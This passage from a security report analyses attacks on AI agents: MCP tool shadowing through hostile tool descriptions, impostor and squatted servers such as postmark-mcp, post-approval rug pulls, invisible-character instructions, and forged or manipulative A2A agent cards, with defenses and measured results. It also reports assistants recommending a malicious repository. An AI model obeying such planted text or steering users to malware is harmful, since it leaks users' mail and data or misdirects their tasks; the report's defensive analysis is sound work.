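### Is the protocol to blame?

Shadowing can be seen as ordinary prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text it reads as material for its task as instructions to follow. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, takes this view and argues that the weakness arises whenever a model has tools and might read untrusted text, rather than being inherent to MCP. In the WhatsApp case, for example, a stranger without a server could send the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and the agent might follow them when it reads the message.

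This account of the mechanism seems right. It also explains why better naming can't solve the problem, since the weather developer isn't pretending to be the email company. Tool descriptions have some advantages over hostile messages for an attacker. A message affects only the conversations in which the agent reads it, while a description can be present in every conversation. A host can also tell its model to ignore any instructions in messages, but it can't do the same for tool descriptions.

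Maloyan and Namiot (2026) disagree with Willison about MCP. In *Breaking the Protocol*, they blame the protocol's lack of boundaries between servers for attacks that spread from one server to another. They ran 847 attack scenarios and compared agents that used MCP with agents that called equivalent functions directly. These cross-server attacks succeeded in 61.3 percent of cases with MCP and 19.7 percent without it. However, direct function calls don't put boundaries in the model's context either, and the paper doesn't isolate which difference between the two setups caused the gap.

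In the same paper's experiment, attacks succeeded 47.8 percent of the time with one server connected, 58.4 percent with two, 67.1 percent with three and 78.3 percent with five, one of which was hostile. Risk plausibly grows as an agent gains more tools for an attacker to misuse, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of servers from that of their type. The four legitimate servers handled files, code repositories, databases and messages, so each addition also brought a new kind of access.

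The 78.3 percent is not a current rate for tool shadowing, either. The researchers tested three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) and inserted their attacks into retrieved content, tool results and servers' requests to the model, not into tool descriptions.

### Defenses in the model

Training has produced the best measured results so far, and it requires nothing from Nora. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, switching from Amazon Nova Pro to Claude Fable 5 cut the success rate from about one in two to one in 230. No choice of framework reduced it nearly as much.

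The drawback is that nobody can know in advance how much protection the model will give. A company can change a model's behavior with an update, and a model that scores well against known attacks may still fail against new ones. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, makes this point about benchmarks in general and cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defenses.

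Instructing the model to be careful helps less. When Maloyan and Namiot added a standing instruction not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of their cross-server attacks fell from 61.3 to 47.2 percent.

### Scanning the descriptions

A host or framework could look for suspicious text before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks for phrases that resemble instructions, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, a false-positive rate of 7.2 percent.

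The first check made all 20 detections. Some of the 25 undetected scenarios placed the attack outside the description, for example in a tool's result. Others used another language, invisible characters or the wording of a company policy.

Six of the nine flagged descriptions named another tool on the same server for a good reason, such as advising the model to use a different file reader. A scanner can detect that a description mentions another tool, but it can't reliably distinguish advice from an attack. A narrower rule might flag only descriptions that mention a different server's tools. That would work in Nora's case, but an attacker could evade it by referring to "outgoing messages" instead of naming a tool.

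Scanning can also give some idea of how common such attacks are. Li and Gao searched tools from about 31,000 directory entries, some of them duplicates, for suspicious wording and found it in 18 servers. Most were openly published demonstrations, and five were the honest servers described earlier whose descriptions call for other tools. Li and Gao report no live shadowing attack, but their word list would have missed a carefully phrased one. The data are from summer 2025.

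### Checking the arguments

The false address is visible in the call to `send_email`, so a good time to stop the attack is just before the host makes that call. The Model Context Protocol specification advises hosts to show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. Hosts that hide those inputs by default ignore the part of this advice most relevant to this attack.

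Whether an approval step prevents a leak can depend on exactly what the user approves. Dongol compares two approval rules in a mathematical model of an agent, using computer-checked proofs. Under the first rule, the user, Alice, approves the next use of the mail tool, whatever its arguments. A malicious instruction can then use her approval to send private data, and her own reply never goes out. Under the second rule, she approves the exact reply, and a monitor blocks a call with any other content. This closes the leak, except that an attacker who can time the messages precisely may learn whether the private data equals Alice's reply.

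In Dongol's second rule, the approved text comes from Alice, but on most hosts the model fills in the call and the user clicks a button. If the model has already inserted the weather developer's address, Nora approves the attack when she approves the exact arguments, unless she notices the address. She may well notice an unfamiliar address the first time, but she probably won't after clicking "Allow" two hundred times.

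A host could rely less on her attention by looking up Tom's address in her contacts without using the model, and refusing any other recipient. It could also require confirmation only when she has never written to the recipient. Each kind of tool needs its own checks. They work well for an email address or a bank account number, but less well for the body of a message, where the model has to be free to write something new.

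### Keeping servers apart

The most thorough defense is to keep the weather server's text away from any model that can send mail. For the message to Tom about being late, the host could leave the weather tools out. For the forecast email, it could run two conversations. A model with only the weather tool would get the forecast, and a model with only the mail tool would send it.

The forecast would still come from the weather developer and could contain instructions. A stricter version lets a model without tools read untrusted text and answer questions about it, while a separate program carries out a plan fixed in advance. Dongol shows that hostile text can't add a tool call in this design, but the text can still corrupt an answer that the plan then sends to someone.

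A rule against sharing data between the mail server and the weather server would not prevent shadowing, because data does not have to pass from one to the other. The message goes from Nora to her email company and then to the attacker's inbox. *Order 66*, the scenario behind *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), leads to a similar conclusion, that a malicious component needs no email access of its own and that isolation has to cover each capability and each flow of data, not just each installed server.

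Dongol proves a version of this. Under his standard, relative security, an agent is secure if it leaks only what a reference agent would also leak. The reference agent follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. In his model of shadowing, the agent reads a malicious server's descriptions before doing anything else. Cutting off that server afterward does not make the agent secure, because the harmful call goes to the trusted mail server, but cutting off every tool except the one that writes to Alice's chosen recipient does make it secure.

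The proof covers a stricter design than Nora's host. It assumes that a trusted program fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, and it excludes agents whose model chooses every call. Dongol also simplifies the mail server by giving it a separate tool for each recipient. Each tool amounts to Hardy's capability for writing to one person. In the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated, the model itself redirected the user's message. The same restriction would block the redirected message, but the intended recipient wouldn't receive anything.

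Separation also costs usefulness. Maloyan and Namiot measured the trade-off for attacks that cross between servers:

| Rule for data passing between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The strictest rule prevents tasks like Nora's forecast email, which pass text from one server to another. The rule in the middle row seems a reasonable compromise, but it relies on users reading each request carefully, and the researchers acknowledge that real users may not. They report a cross-server rate of 8.7 percent for AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol. The extension uses the middle rule by default, so that figure seems to describe its strictest setting.

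### Who should do the checking?

Shaikh and Montaruli reported problems to four organizations in five separate disclosures, and all five were unsuccessful. The reasons differed:

| Recipient | Reason for rejecting the report |
|---|---|
| MCP's software kit | Hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls |
| LangChain, first report | The library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them |
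| LangChain, second report | The reported gap in checking tool inputs is intended behavior |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | An attacker must already control a server, and AutoGen's documentation treats servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service |

Each of these positions is defensible on its own. LangChain can't know which descriptions are honest, and the scanner's results suggest that a simple filter would miss more than half of the attacks and annoy some honest developers. The MCP team is right that the host sees the final call and is well placed to stop it. But Li and Gao's tests show that the host can fail to do so when it leaves the decision to the model and hides the details from the user.

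Microsoft's and deepset's answers depend on what it means to trust a server. Nora may reasonably trust the weather developer to supply forecasts, and she expects little harm from a bad one. But she has never considered whether to trust him with her mail, and no host has prompted her to. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification tells hosts to treat descriptions of a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it doesn't specify how a host should act on that distrust while still giving the description to its model.

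Of the four organizations, only deepset agreed to change anything: it promised to explain the risk more clearly in Haystack's documentation.

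## How does an impostor server get installed?

When deepset answered that users should vet outside servers, it assumed that Nora can tell whose server she is installing. She finds an entry in a directory, follows its link and copies a few lines into her host's configuration file, without ever dealing directly with the developer. An impostor can get in at any of these steps, or later, because a server can change after she installs it.

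An impostor server can also do more damage than an attack that works through the model. A local server is an ordinary program, and the host starts it on Nora's computer with her permissions. If she installs the wrong one, it can steal her files without misleading the model.

### From a listing to a running program

Li and Gao divide the directories into two kinds. Centralized directories, such as Smithery and npm (the main public store of JavaScript packages), hold the servers' files. Decentralized directories list only a name, a description and a link for each server. In the four decentralized directories they studied (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP), 99 percent of the links led to GitHub.

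Suppose the weather developer's GitHub page tells Nora to add this to her configuration file:

```json
"weather": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["keswick-weather-mcp@latest"]
}
```

The first word is the label she will see in her host. The program `npx` fetches a package from npm and runs it, and `@latest` makes it use the newest version each time the host starts the server. For a remote server, the entry would contain a web address instead.

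| Step | What Nora relies on | How the wrong party can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Following the link | It still leads to the original developer | A stranger takes over an abandoned account |
| Choosing an entry | It is the server she had in mind | Someone has registered a similar name |
| Copying the configuration | It names the right package | An impostor wrote the page, or nobody owns the package name yet |
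| Starting the server | The package contains the developer's own code | An attacker has broken into the developer's account |
| Updating | The developer is still honest | He adds something harmful to the next version |

### Links that outlast their owners

Li and Gao's 2025 survey found 1,379 dead links to servers that the four decentralized directories still listed as active. For 212 of these links, GitHub no longer had an account with the developer's name, so a stranger could apparently claim the name. Of those 212 links, 111 were on mcp.so and 95 were on MCP Market.

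Renamed accounts are harder to notice because the links still work. When a developer renames an account, GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but it also makes the old name available. If someone else registers that name and creates a repository (a project's folder on GitHub) with the same name as the original, the redirect ends and the directory's link leads to the newcomer's files. Li and Gao found 304 entries exposed this way, about half of them in MCP Store. They also found 139 cases where a server with the same name had been resubmitted from the new account, so users could find both entries and pick the exposed one.

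The 212 and 304 entries add up to about 1 percent of the listings in these directories. They are opportunities for a takeover, and Li and Gao don't report that anyone had used one. They checked whether each account name existed but didn't try to register any of the names. Some servers appear in more than one directory, so the number of distinct servers is probably lower.

An attacker could sometimes take over a server while its owner was still active. mcp.so displays configuration examples that developers submit, and some developers had pasted in their own GitHub tokens, which work like passwords for software. Li and Gao found nine tokens in 5,659 examples, and five still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have altered the owner's real server. mcp.so didn't reply to their report, but when they repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired.

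### Similar names, different owners

Developers who publish MCP servers on npm often add "mcp" or "server" to a product's name, but they follow no common rule about where to put it. Li and Gao grouped packages whose names differed only in these additions, like `package-mcp` and `package-mcp-server`. In 80.6 percent of the 408 groups they found, the packages had different maintainers.

This figure shows that server names are ambiguous, not that anyone acted maliciously. Two programmers who have never met could each write a server for the same note-taking program and name them `notes-mcp` and `mcp-notes`. Their packages would form a group with different maintainers, although neither programmer is impersonating anyone. Li and Gao compared the maintainers in each group, not what the packages did. Their account of the figure is also unclear, because they write that they excluded groups in which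 one developer maintained every package. That would leave only groups with different maintainers, so the share should be 100 percent.

A harmless package can look exactly like a squatter's. The real server for the TwitterAPIs platform is `@twitterapis/mcp`, but its publisher also registered `twitterapis-mcp`, which only directs people to the real one. The publisher explains in a note, reproduced in Socket's *twitterapis-mcp*, that reserving the name "is cheaper than contesting it later".

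The part of a package name before the slash is a scope, a prefix that npm reserves for one account or organization. A scope helps only people who know which one is genuine. According to SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting*, npm gives scopes to whoever asks first and doesn't check trademarks.

Intent can be hard to judge even when a package does something objectionable. In June 2026, the security database OSV added `mcp-server-github`, which a hurried user could mistake for the official `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) classes it as malicious because, when installed, it sends the computer's name, the current folder and some software details to an address its author controls. OSV's *MAL-2026-5480* (2026) reports that another package, `mcp-server-notion`, sends the same kind of data to the same address, but that its author calls it a security-research "canary".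 Pkg Stats' *mcp-server-git* shows a notice for a third package, `mcp-server-git`, that describes an authorized bug bounty project. If the notices are true, the author wanted to count people who install the wrong package, but collected their data without asking.

People sometimes enter the wrong server name. The security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,000 Claude Code configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found mistyped and near-identical server names.

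Sometimes the instructions themselves are wrong. Aikido, another security company, searched npm documentation for `npx` commands that named packages nobody had registered, and it has since claimed 128 of those names. If someone else had claimed one first, a user who copied the command correctly would have run whatever that person published. The problem is related to dependency confusion, in which a public package takes the place of a private one with the same name.

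### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. It had published the code for an MCP server on GitHub but says it had not put the server on npm. A developer with no connection to the company took the unclaimed name `postmark-mcp` on npm. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the case, he used a copy of Postmark's code.

The copy worked as expected, and Koi counted 15 harmless versions. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email, including any password resets and invoices, to an outside address. This was not visible to the model, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the model's call and then reported that the email had been sent.

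Koi's scanning software flagged the new version because its behavior had changed. Koi contacted the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations from npm, but copies already installed would keep forwarding their users' mail. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

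It isn't clear how many people the package affected. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that about 20 percent were in active use and offered a guess that 300 organizations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads. The two download figures are consistent if the package was on npm for little more than a week.

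ThaiCERT dates the package's first upload to 15 September, two days before the harmful version. If that is correct, the package had almost no track record, and its users were probably relying on Postmark's name. Koi, by contrast, describes a tool that users can trust for months before it becomes harmful, and Postmark says the developer "built trust over 15 versions".

### Fake servers in bulk

*AgentBaiting* (2026), by the business web browser company Island, describes the best-documented case from 2026, which involved about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 posed as MCP servers or as Skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task. The attackers copied real projects and real developers' profiles. One fake account name differed from the original by a single character.

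Island found more than 600 listings for these repositories in public directories, including mcp.so and MCP Market. It couldn't determine whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the directories had collected them automatically. Some directories also reproduced the attackers' installation instructions, which made the fakes look more credible.

Many of these "servers" may not be servers at all. One repository advertised 263 tools for Databricks, a data-analysis service, but the download that Island examined contained only malware and no MCP server. The operation's malware steals saved passwords and active login sessions. Checking tool definitions can't protect against a download like this, because it doesn't contain any.

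Island also reports more than 14 million downloads. That total covers about 200 repositories across the whole operation, many of them unrelated to AI, and a download doesn't necessarily mean an infection.

AI assistants made some of the same mistakes as people. When Island asked Gemini for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini's first recommendation was a malicious repository. ChatGPT recommended the same one as the best place to start. Claude Code, asked to find a Skill, recommended a safe one but also relayed the installation instructions for a malicious alternative. In other runs, it inspected that alternative's repository more closely and refused to recommend it. Island doesn't report how often each result occurred, so these examples don't show how common the problem is.

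Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a smaller case from February 2026, in which attackers faked a reputation for their server. They cloned a server for the Oura health-tracking ring, used fake GitHub accounts as its contributors, left out the original author and submitted the clone to MCP Market.

In late November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported two fake servers for cryptocurrency exchanges. The malware started as soon as the host launched the server, before the agent had called any tool (The Hacker News, *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users*, 2026), so a prompt asking the user to approve a tool call would have come too late to stop it.

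When users copied a cryptocurrency address, the malware replaced it with one belonging to the attackers. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, though Apiiro doesn't equate this sum with victims' losses. The operation's repositories ranked first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried. Of the 1,319 accounts that had interacted with the repositories it measured, 1,222 looked like part of a batch of fake accounts. A high search ranking or many stars is therefore weak evidence that a server is genuine.

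### When an approved server changes

Even if Nora installs the right server from the right developer, the server can alter a tool after she has accepted it. This is often called a rug pull. Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration worked this way.

Hosts make such changes easy because they fetch the current definitions when they restart a server, and Li and Gao found that hosts don't validate them. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that MCP's change notices are meant to make the host refresh its list, not ask the user again.

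Pinning can detect a changed definition. The host stores a hash of the definition when Nora approves it and compares this with a new hash whenever it fetches the list. The shortened hashes below are invented:

| Event | Description of `get_forecast` | Hash | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora approves the tool | Return the weather forecast for a place and day | `a41f…` | Stores the hash |
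| The host restarts | Return the weather forecast for a place and day | `a41f…` | Continues |
| The developer rewords the description | Return the weather forecast for a place and date | `09c7…` | Stops and asks Nora |
| The developer adds a false rule about outgoing mail | The approved sentence, followed by the false rule | `e5b2…` | Stops and asks Nora |

The hash has to cover the tool's name and input schema as well as its description. A changed hash shows that something has changed but not whether the change is harmful, so the host responds to the new wording and to the attack in the same way. Showing Nora the old and new versions side by side would help her tell a harmless change from an attack, although frequent harmless changes could make her less attentive here too.

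Pinning tool definitions can't protect the user from a server that was harmful from the start, nor can it detect a change in behavior that leaves the definitions unchanged, as happened with postmark-mcp. Koi reports that version 1.0.16 changed nothing except the added line, so the definitions would have had the same hashes. Pinning the package itself to version 1.0.15, instead of requesting the latest version, would have prevented the move to the harmful one, but the user would also miss security fixes until she updated. She can't pin a remote server's program, because the operator can replace it at any time and the host never receives a copy to compare.

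### What the approval screen leaves out

Asking Nora again helps only if she can see what she is approving. Rashidi's July 2026 study tested whether an approval screen shows the same text that the model receives. He built a hostile server, connected a client to it, and tried eight ways of placing instructions in its tool names, descriptions, schemas and error messages. In all eight cases, the text reached the point where a host would pass it to a model. A simple keyword filter missed four of them.

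One of the eight was also invisible on the approval screen. It used valid text characters that have no visible shape in ordinary fonts, so a reviewer would see a harmless description while the model received additional instructions.

The screen was part of Rashidi's own test software, which removes invisible characters by design. He didn't check how Cursor, Claude Desktop or other hosts display them. The result therefore shows what can happen on a host that removes these characters, but not how many hosts do.

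Rashidi also reports that none of the eight techniques forced a new approval, but only one of them changed a definition after approval, so only that one is relevant to this result. He obtained the same results with three Python libraries for building servers, which suggests that the cause is a missing requirement in the protocol rather than a fault in one library.

These tests didn't use a language model, so they show what text a model would receive but not whether it would act on it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's November 2026 tests, which did use models, the Unicode attacks had a 0 percent success rate. The two results are compatible, since a model can receive hidden text without understanding it or acting on it. The second result is reassuring about the attacks they tried, but hidden text still isn't safe to ignore, because future models may process it differently.

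Hosts can fix this without relying on the model. Rashidi recommends that they either show a mark for every character they can't draw or reject definitions containing such characters. Hosts would also have to show the whole text, since users can't see ordinary words outside the visible part of a box either.

### Names tied to an account or domain

The official MCP Registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) launched as a preview on 8 September 2025, restricts who can publish under a given name. Each server's name starts with a namespace tied to a GitHub account or a web domain. For example, only someone signed in to the GitHub account "alice" can publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`, and a company that owns example.com can publish under `com.example/`. To prove it controls the domain, the company puts a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website.

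Only an owner of a GitHub organization can publish a server under the organization's name. Ordinary members used to be able to do this too, and the change prevents a junior member from replacing the organization's server with their own.

These checks verify only that the publisher controls an account or a domain, so a dishonest publisher can pass them. The published rules also don't reserve the part of a server's name after the slash for the owner of a product. The weather developer couldn't publish under the email company's domain, but he could publish a server called "mail" under his own GitHub name. To spot the impostor, Nora would have to read the namespace and know which one her email company uses. A GitHub namespace also depends on an account name, and Li and Gao's 212 dead links show that such names can become available to strangers.

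The Registry would have given only limited protection against postmark-mcp. Its rules would have stopped the developer from using a namespace based on Postmark's domain, but they don't control names on npm, where users got the package. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* explains that the Registry stores descriptions and installation instructions, while npm and similar services host the programs.

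The Registry also has to check that a publisher controls the package behind an entry. For a program packaged with Docker, the publisher adds a label containing the server's Registry name, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. Only someone who controls the package can add the label. An earlier version of the Registry's software skipped this check if the store holding the package refused the request because of too much traffic, which let publishers link their entries to packages they didn't control. releasealert.dev rates the flaw as low in severity and reports that version 1.7.9 fixed it.

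According to Model Context Protocol, a version's entry can't change once a developer has published it. This makes an existing entry harder to redirect, but the server sends the tool definition separately when it runs, so the host still has to pin that definition too.

The MCP Registry's maintainers don't promise to inspect the servers they list. In their moderation policy, they tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", and they leave most of the inspection to package stores and other directories. In May 2025, before the Registry launched, one maintainer told Socket that code scanning and measures against tool poisoning would have to wait for later versions. The maintainers can remove an impostor after someone reports it, but by then people may have installed it.

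The Registry was still in preview at the end of November 2026. According to Model Context Protocol, hosts should get their listings from other directories that build on the Registry, not directly from it, so Nora may never see the verified namespace. She can also bypass the Registry by copying a configuration from a web page, as she did for the weather server.

### Signed definitions

A digital signature could provide evidence of who approved a change, which a hash can't. In a system with signed, versioned definitions, the email company would sign each version of `send_email`. Nora's host would check the signature with the company's public key and ask her before accepting a new version. A squatter could copy the definition's wording but couldn't sign a changed version as the email company.

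In 2025, Bhatt and colleagues proposed a system of this kind called ETDI. Rashidi says it combines tool definitions based on OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to an account, with policies that control what each tool may do. It targets squatting and changes made after approval. He notes that it doesn't prevent a properly registered tool from hiding instructions in its description. It also can't show that the program behind the definition behaves as described.

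Signed definitions would also need someone to vouch for each company's key. On the web, certificate authorities do this, and transparency logs help outsiders notice their mistakes. MCP has no equivalent that every server must use. Shen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the protocol doesn't require a cryptographic identity for servers or proof that their content is unaltered. They said trust rests on a server's web address or its location on the user's computer. ETDI is a proposal that developers could adopt, so Nora can't expect her host to provide its protection.

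Signing is further along for npm packages, which can carry provenance, a signed record of the project and the automated process that produced them. A squatter can't use provenance to attribute a package to someone else's project, but attackers who break into the real project may be able to publish with valid provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that a compromised package had valid provenance in September 2026. Socket reports that ten malicious versions of another package, OpenAPI React Query Codegen, also had valid provenance.

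## How can one agent pass for another?

When Nora's agent hands a job to another agent, it sees only a description by that agent's operator, then some progress reports and a result. It has to judge from these whether it is dealing with the right party. It doesn't receive a program or a list of tools that someone could inspect, as her host does when she installs a server.

Suppose Nora asks her host to book a room in Keswick for Saturday night. Her host supports the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), so it can pass the job to a hotel company's booking agent. Here the host acts as an orchestrator, an agent that finds other agents and gives them work.

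### From an address to a booking

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe how an orchestrator gets from a request to a result. With some details from Ghumare, the steps for Nora's booking would be:

1. **The orchestrator finds the Agent Card.** It may have the card's address in its settings or get it from a directory. Otherwise it can try a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, on the hotel company's domain. A2A has no standard registry of agents.
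2. **It reads the card.** The orchestrator's software puts the card's free text into the model's context, much as a host does with tool definitions.
3. **The model decides whether to use the agent.** A card lists an agent's skills as names, descriptions, tags and examples, with no formal definition of what a skill means. Matching a task to an agent is therefore usually a judgment by the model.
4. **The software picks an address.** The card lists the agent's addresses in order of preference, and the orchestrator takes the first one whose format it supports.
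5. **The orchestrator sends the task.** The other agent usually returns a task ID. The orchestrator can then ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them, or supply a web address where the other agent can send them.

No person has to approve any of this. The address in step 4 also comes from the card, and Ghumare describes an unverified card as "a URL a stranger chose for you." Whoever controls the card therefore controls where Nora's request goes.

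### One field out of fourteen

Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields for a card, eight of them required. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mark four as free text that a model reads. The grouping of the others below is by what they tell the orchestrator:

| Fields | What they contain | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description`, `skills`, `provider` | Free text by the operator | All but `provider` |
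| `supportedInterfaces` | The addresses for sending tasks | Yes |
| `version`, `capabilities`, `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | The operator's statements in a fixed format | Yes |
| `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | Links | No |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | How a caller must authenticate itself | No |
| `signatures` | Digital signatures over the card | No |

Only the last field can carry proof of where the card came from, and operators can leave it out.

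The two security fields might require Nora's host to sign in through a particular service before it sends a task. This protects the hotel's agent from strangers, but the fields don't show that the agent belongs to the hotel company. Operators can also leave these fields out, and a sample JavaScript server in Ghumare's guide runs with authentication switched off.

The encrypted web connection is evidence only that the server controls the domain name Nora's host asked for. If her host asked for an impostor's domain, the connection is just as valid.

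To sign a card, the operator removes the `signatures` field and converts the rest to a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference. The operator then signs the result with a private key and adds the signature to the card, along with a label for the key and often a web address where others can fetch the matching public key. To check the card, an orchestrator repeats the conversion and tests the signature. According to AG2's *card signing*, the documentation for one of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli tested, a signature has an advantage over a secure connection because it stays with the card when someone saves the card or passes it through a registry.

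The protection a signature gives depends heavily on where the public key comes from. AG2 describes a signature as tying the card to a key that the client already trusts. In Ghumare's example, the key is hosted on the agent's own website. If an orchestrator fetches the key from there without having seen it before, an attacker who takes over the site can replace both the card and the key, and the new signature will be valid. Ghumare says that a signature protects the card's integrity, but the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organization behind the key.

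Developers also have to choose to use signatures. In AG2, signing and checking cards are both optional, and the necessary software has to be installed separately.

In *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, the developer Pico used their own tool to score every public card they could find. None of the 17 cards from other operators was signed. The eighteenth card, Pico's own, was the only one that didn't get an F. This small sample is weak evidence about the exact share of signed cards, but it doesn't suggest that signing is common.

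### Three different mistakes

Nora's host could be wrong about the hotel's agent in several ways, and a signed card helps with only some of them.

| Mistake | Example | Does a signature on the card help? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged card | An impostor publishes a copy of the hotel's card on another domain | Yes, if the host already knows the hotel's key and insists on it |
| Replaced card | An attacker breaks into the hotel's website and changes the address for tasks | Yes, if the host already has the key from elsewhere |
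| Genuine card, false claims | The hotel's own card promises things its agent doesn't do | No |
| Misattributed message | During the booking, someone else's message passes for the hotel's or for Nora's | No, because the signature covers only the card |

The first two rows are versions of one problem, a card that the named company didn't write.

### Forged and replaced cards

Security researchers described forged cards within weeks of A2A's release. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) warned that an attacker could publish a false card on a malicious domain and use it to take over tasks, collect data or pose as another agent. Ghumare cites a variant described by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The company calls this "shadowing", although it has little in common with tool shadowing.

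Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, measured whether models can pick a genuine card out of a group of near-copies. They used a model to write cards for invented agents, such as banking assistants and travel planners, then made copies of each card that differed in a single detail. Some copies had a letter in a name replaced with a similar-looking letter from another alphabet, while others had a new version number or a different web address. A model acting as the orchestrator then chose one card. The attack counted as successful if the model chose any card other than the original.

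On average, the attack succeeded in 82.0 percent of travel cases, 81.6 percent of healthcare cases and 82.8 percent of finance cases. Each field had 100 test cases. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. Grok 4 did best but still made mistakes.

These rates sound alarming until one works out how often a model would fail by picking at random. The paper describes ten altered copies per original, but the published instructions mention ten cards in total, so a random choice would be wrong 90 or 91 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also tried smaller groups:

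| Altered copies | Attack success | Success if the model picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 9 or 10 (main test) | About 82% | 90% or 91% |

The models therefore could hardly tell the original from the copies, doing slightly better than chance in the main test and slightly worse in the others. An orchestrator choosing at random would produce most of the rise from 76 to 95 percent, which Li and colleagues read as a sign that a few more fakes make discovery collapse.

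The models may not have had much reason to distinguish copies from originals. The benchmark's basic instructions are to choose a card that can do the job, with no mention of fakes, and nearly all the copies list the same skills as the original. Most of the answers marked wrong are therefore reasonable under those instructions. A second set of instructions warns about near-duplicates and tells the model to check for a valid signature, but the card template has no signature field. The paper reports one average for each field of work and doesn't separate the results by instruction set.

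Choosing an altered copy is also harmless by itself in most cases. The published instructions for making the copies cover nine kinds of change, only one of which alters the web address that receives the task. If Nora's host chose a card with a false version number but the hotel's real address, her booking would still go to the hotel. So 82 percent is not an estimate of how often an attacker would receive a task.

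I think the benchmark is stronger evidence against relying on a model to tell which agent card is genuine than against any particular model. If a card differs from the original by one letter, nothing in it shows which came first, and a model can't verify a signature by reading it. Ordinary software with the right key can verify the signature before the model sees any card.

### The cards on the public web

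Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried to measure how many Agent Cards exist and how many are suspicious. They requested a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They received 310 unique cards that contained all the required fields, about one for every 116,000 domains. The search probably missed agents on subdomains, and it couldn't have reached those inside company networks.

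Two people independently labeled every card. They agreed on 300 of the 310 and settled the rest by discussion:

| Label | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 282 | 91.0% |
| Suspicious | 27 | 8.7% |
| Malicious | 1 | 0.3% |

The labels describe only the wording of the cards. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the agents behaved as described. The study also can't show how many of the 310 were forgeries, because a perfect copy of the hotel company's card on an impostor's domain would contain nothing objectionable and would count as benign.

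Many operators also make honest mistakes in their cards. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports a check of 22,341 entries in its catalogue of companies and services that offer programming interfaces. It found 65 organizations that publish a card, but a client following the specification could read only ten of those cards. Others had a list where the specification calls for an object, or the reverse, or had nothing at the standard path. Operators get no error message when they publish a faulty card, so they may never learn of the fault. A malformed card is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent. Orchestrators that tolerate such errors will find more agents, but they lose a possible warning sign.

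#### The card that asked to come first

The one card that both reviewers called malicious belongs to an agent named Einstein, on the domain emc2ai.io. Its description reads mostly like advertising, with claims of 94.7 percent accuracy and the industry's widest support for agent protocols. Among these claims, the author wrote that Einstein should come first whenever someone recommends AI agents for cryptocurrency or tools for analyzing blockchains.

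Guirao Aguilera and colleagues call this ranking manipulation. They point out that the sentence isn't phrased as a command, so it doesn't resemble the usual prompt injection. Their rule-based checker detected the boasting and the precise accuracy figure and rated the card suspicious, while their language-model judges rated it malicious.

"Malicious" seems a strong word for it. The operator was promoting its own agent under its own name, and people have long written web pages to rank higher in search engines. The difference is that an orchestrator's model may treat the sentence as guidance and put Einstein first without any explanation, though nobody tested whether it would. This is the only clear case in 310 cards.

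### Genuine cards with false claims

Einstein's card is an example of the second mistake. The card comes from the party it names, but the orchestrator shouldn't take it at face value. A signature would confirm that emc2ai.io's operator wrote the sentence, but it wouldn't show whether an orchestrator should follow it.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the ways of manipulating a card into ten types with three aims:

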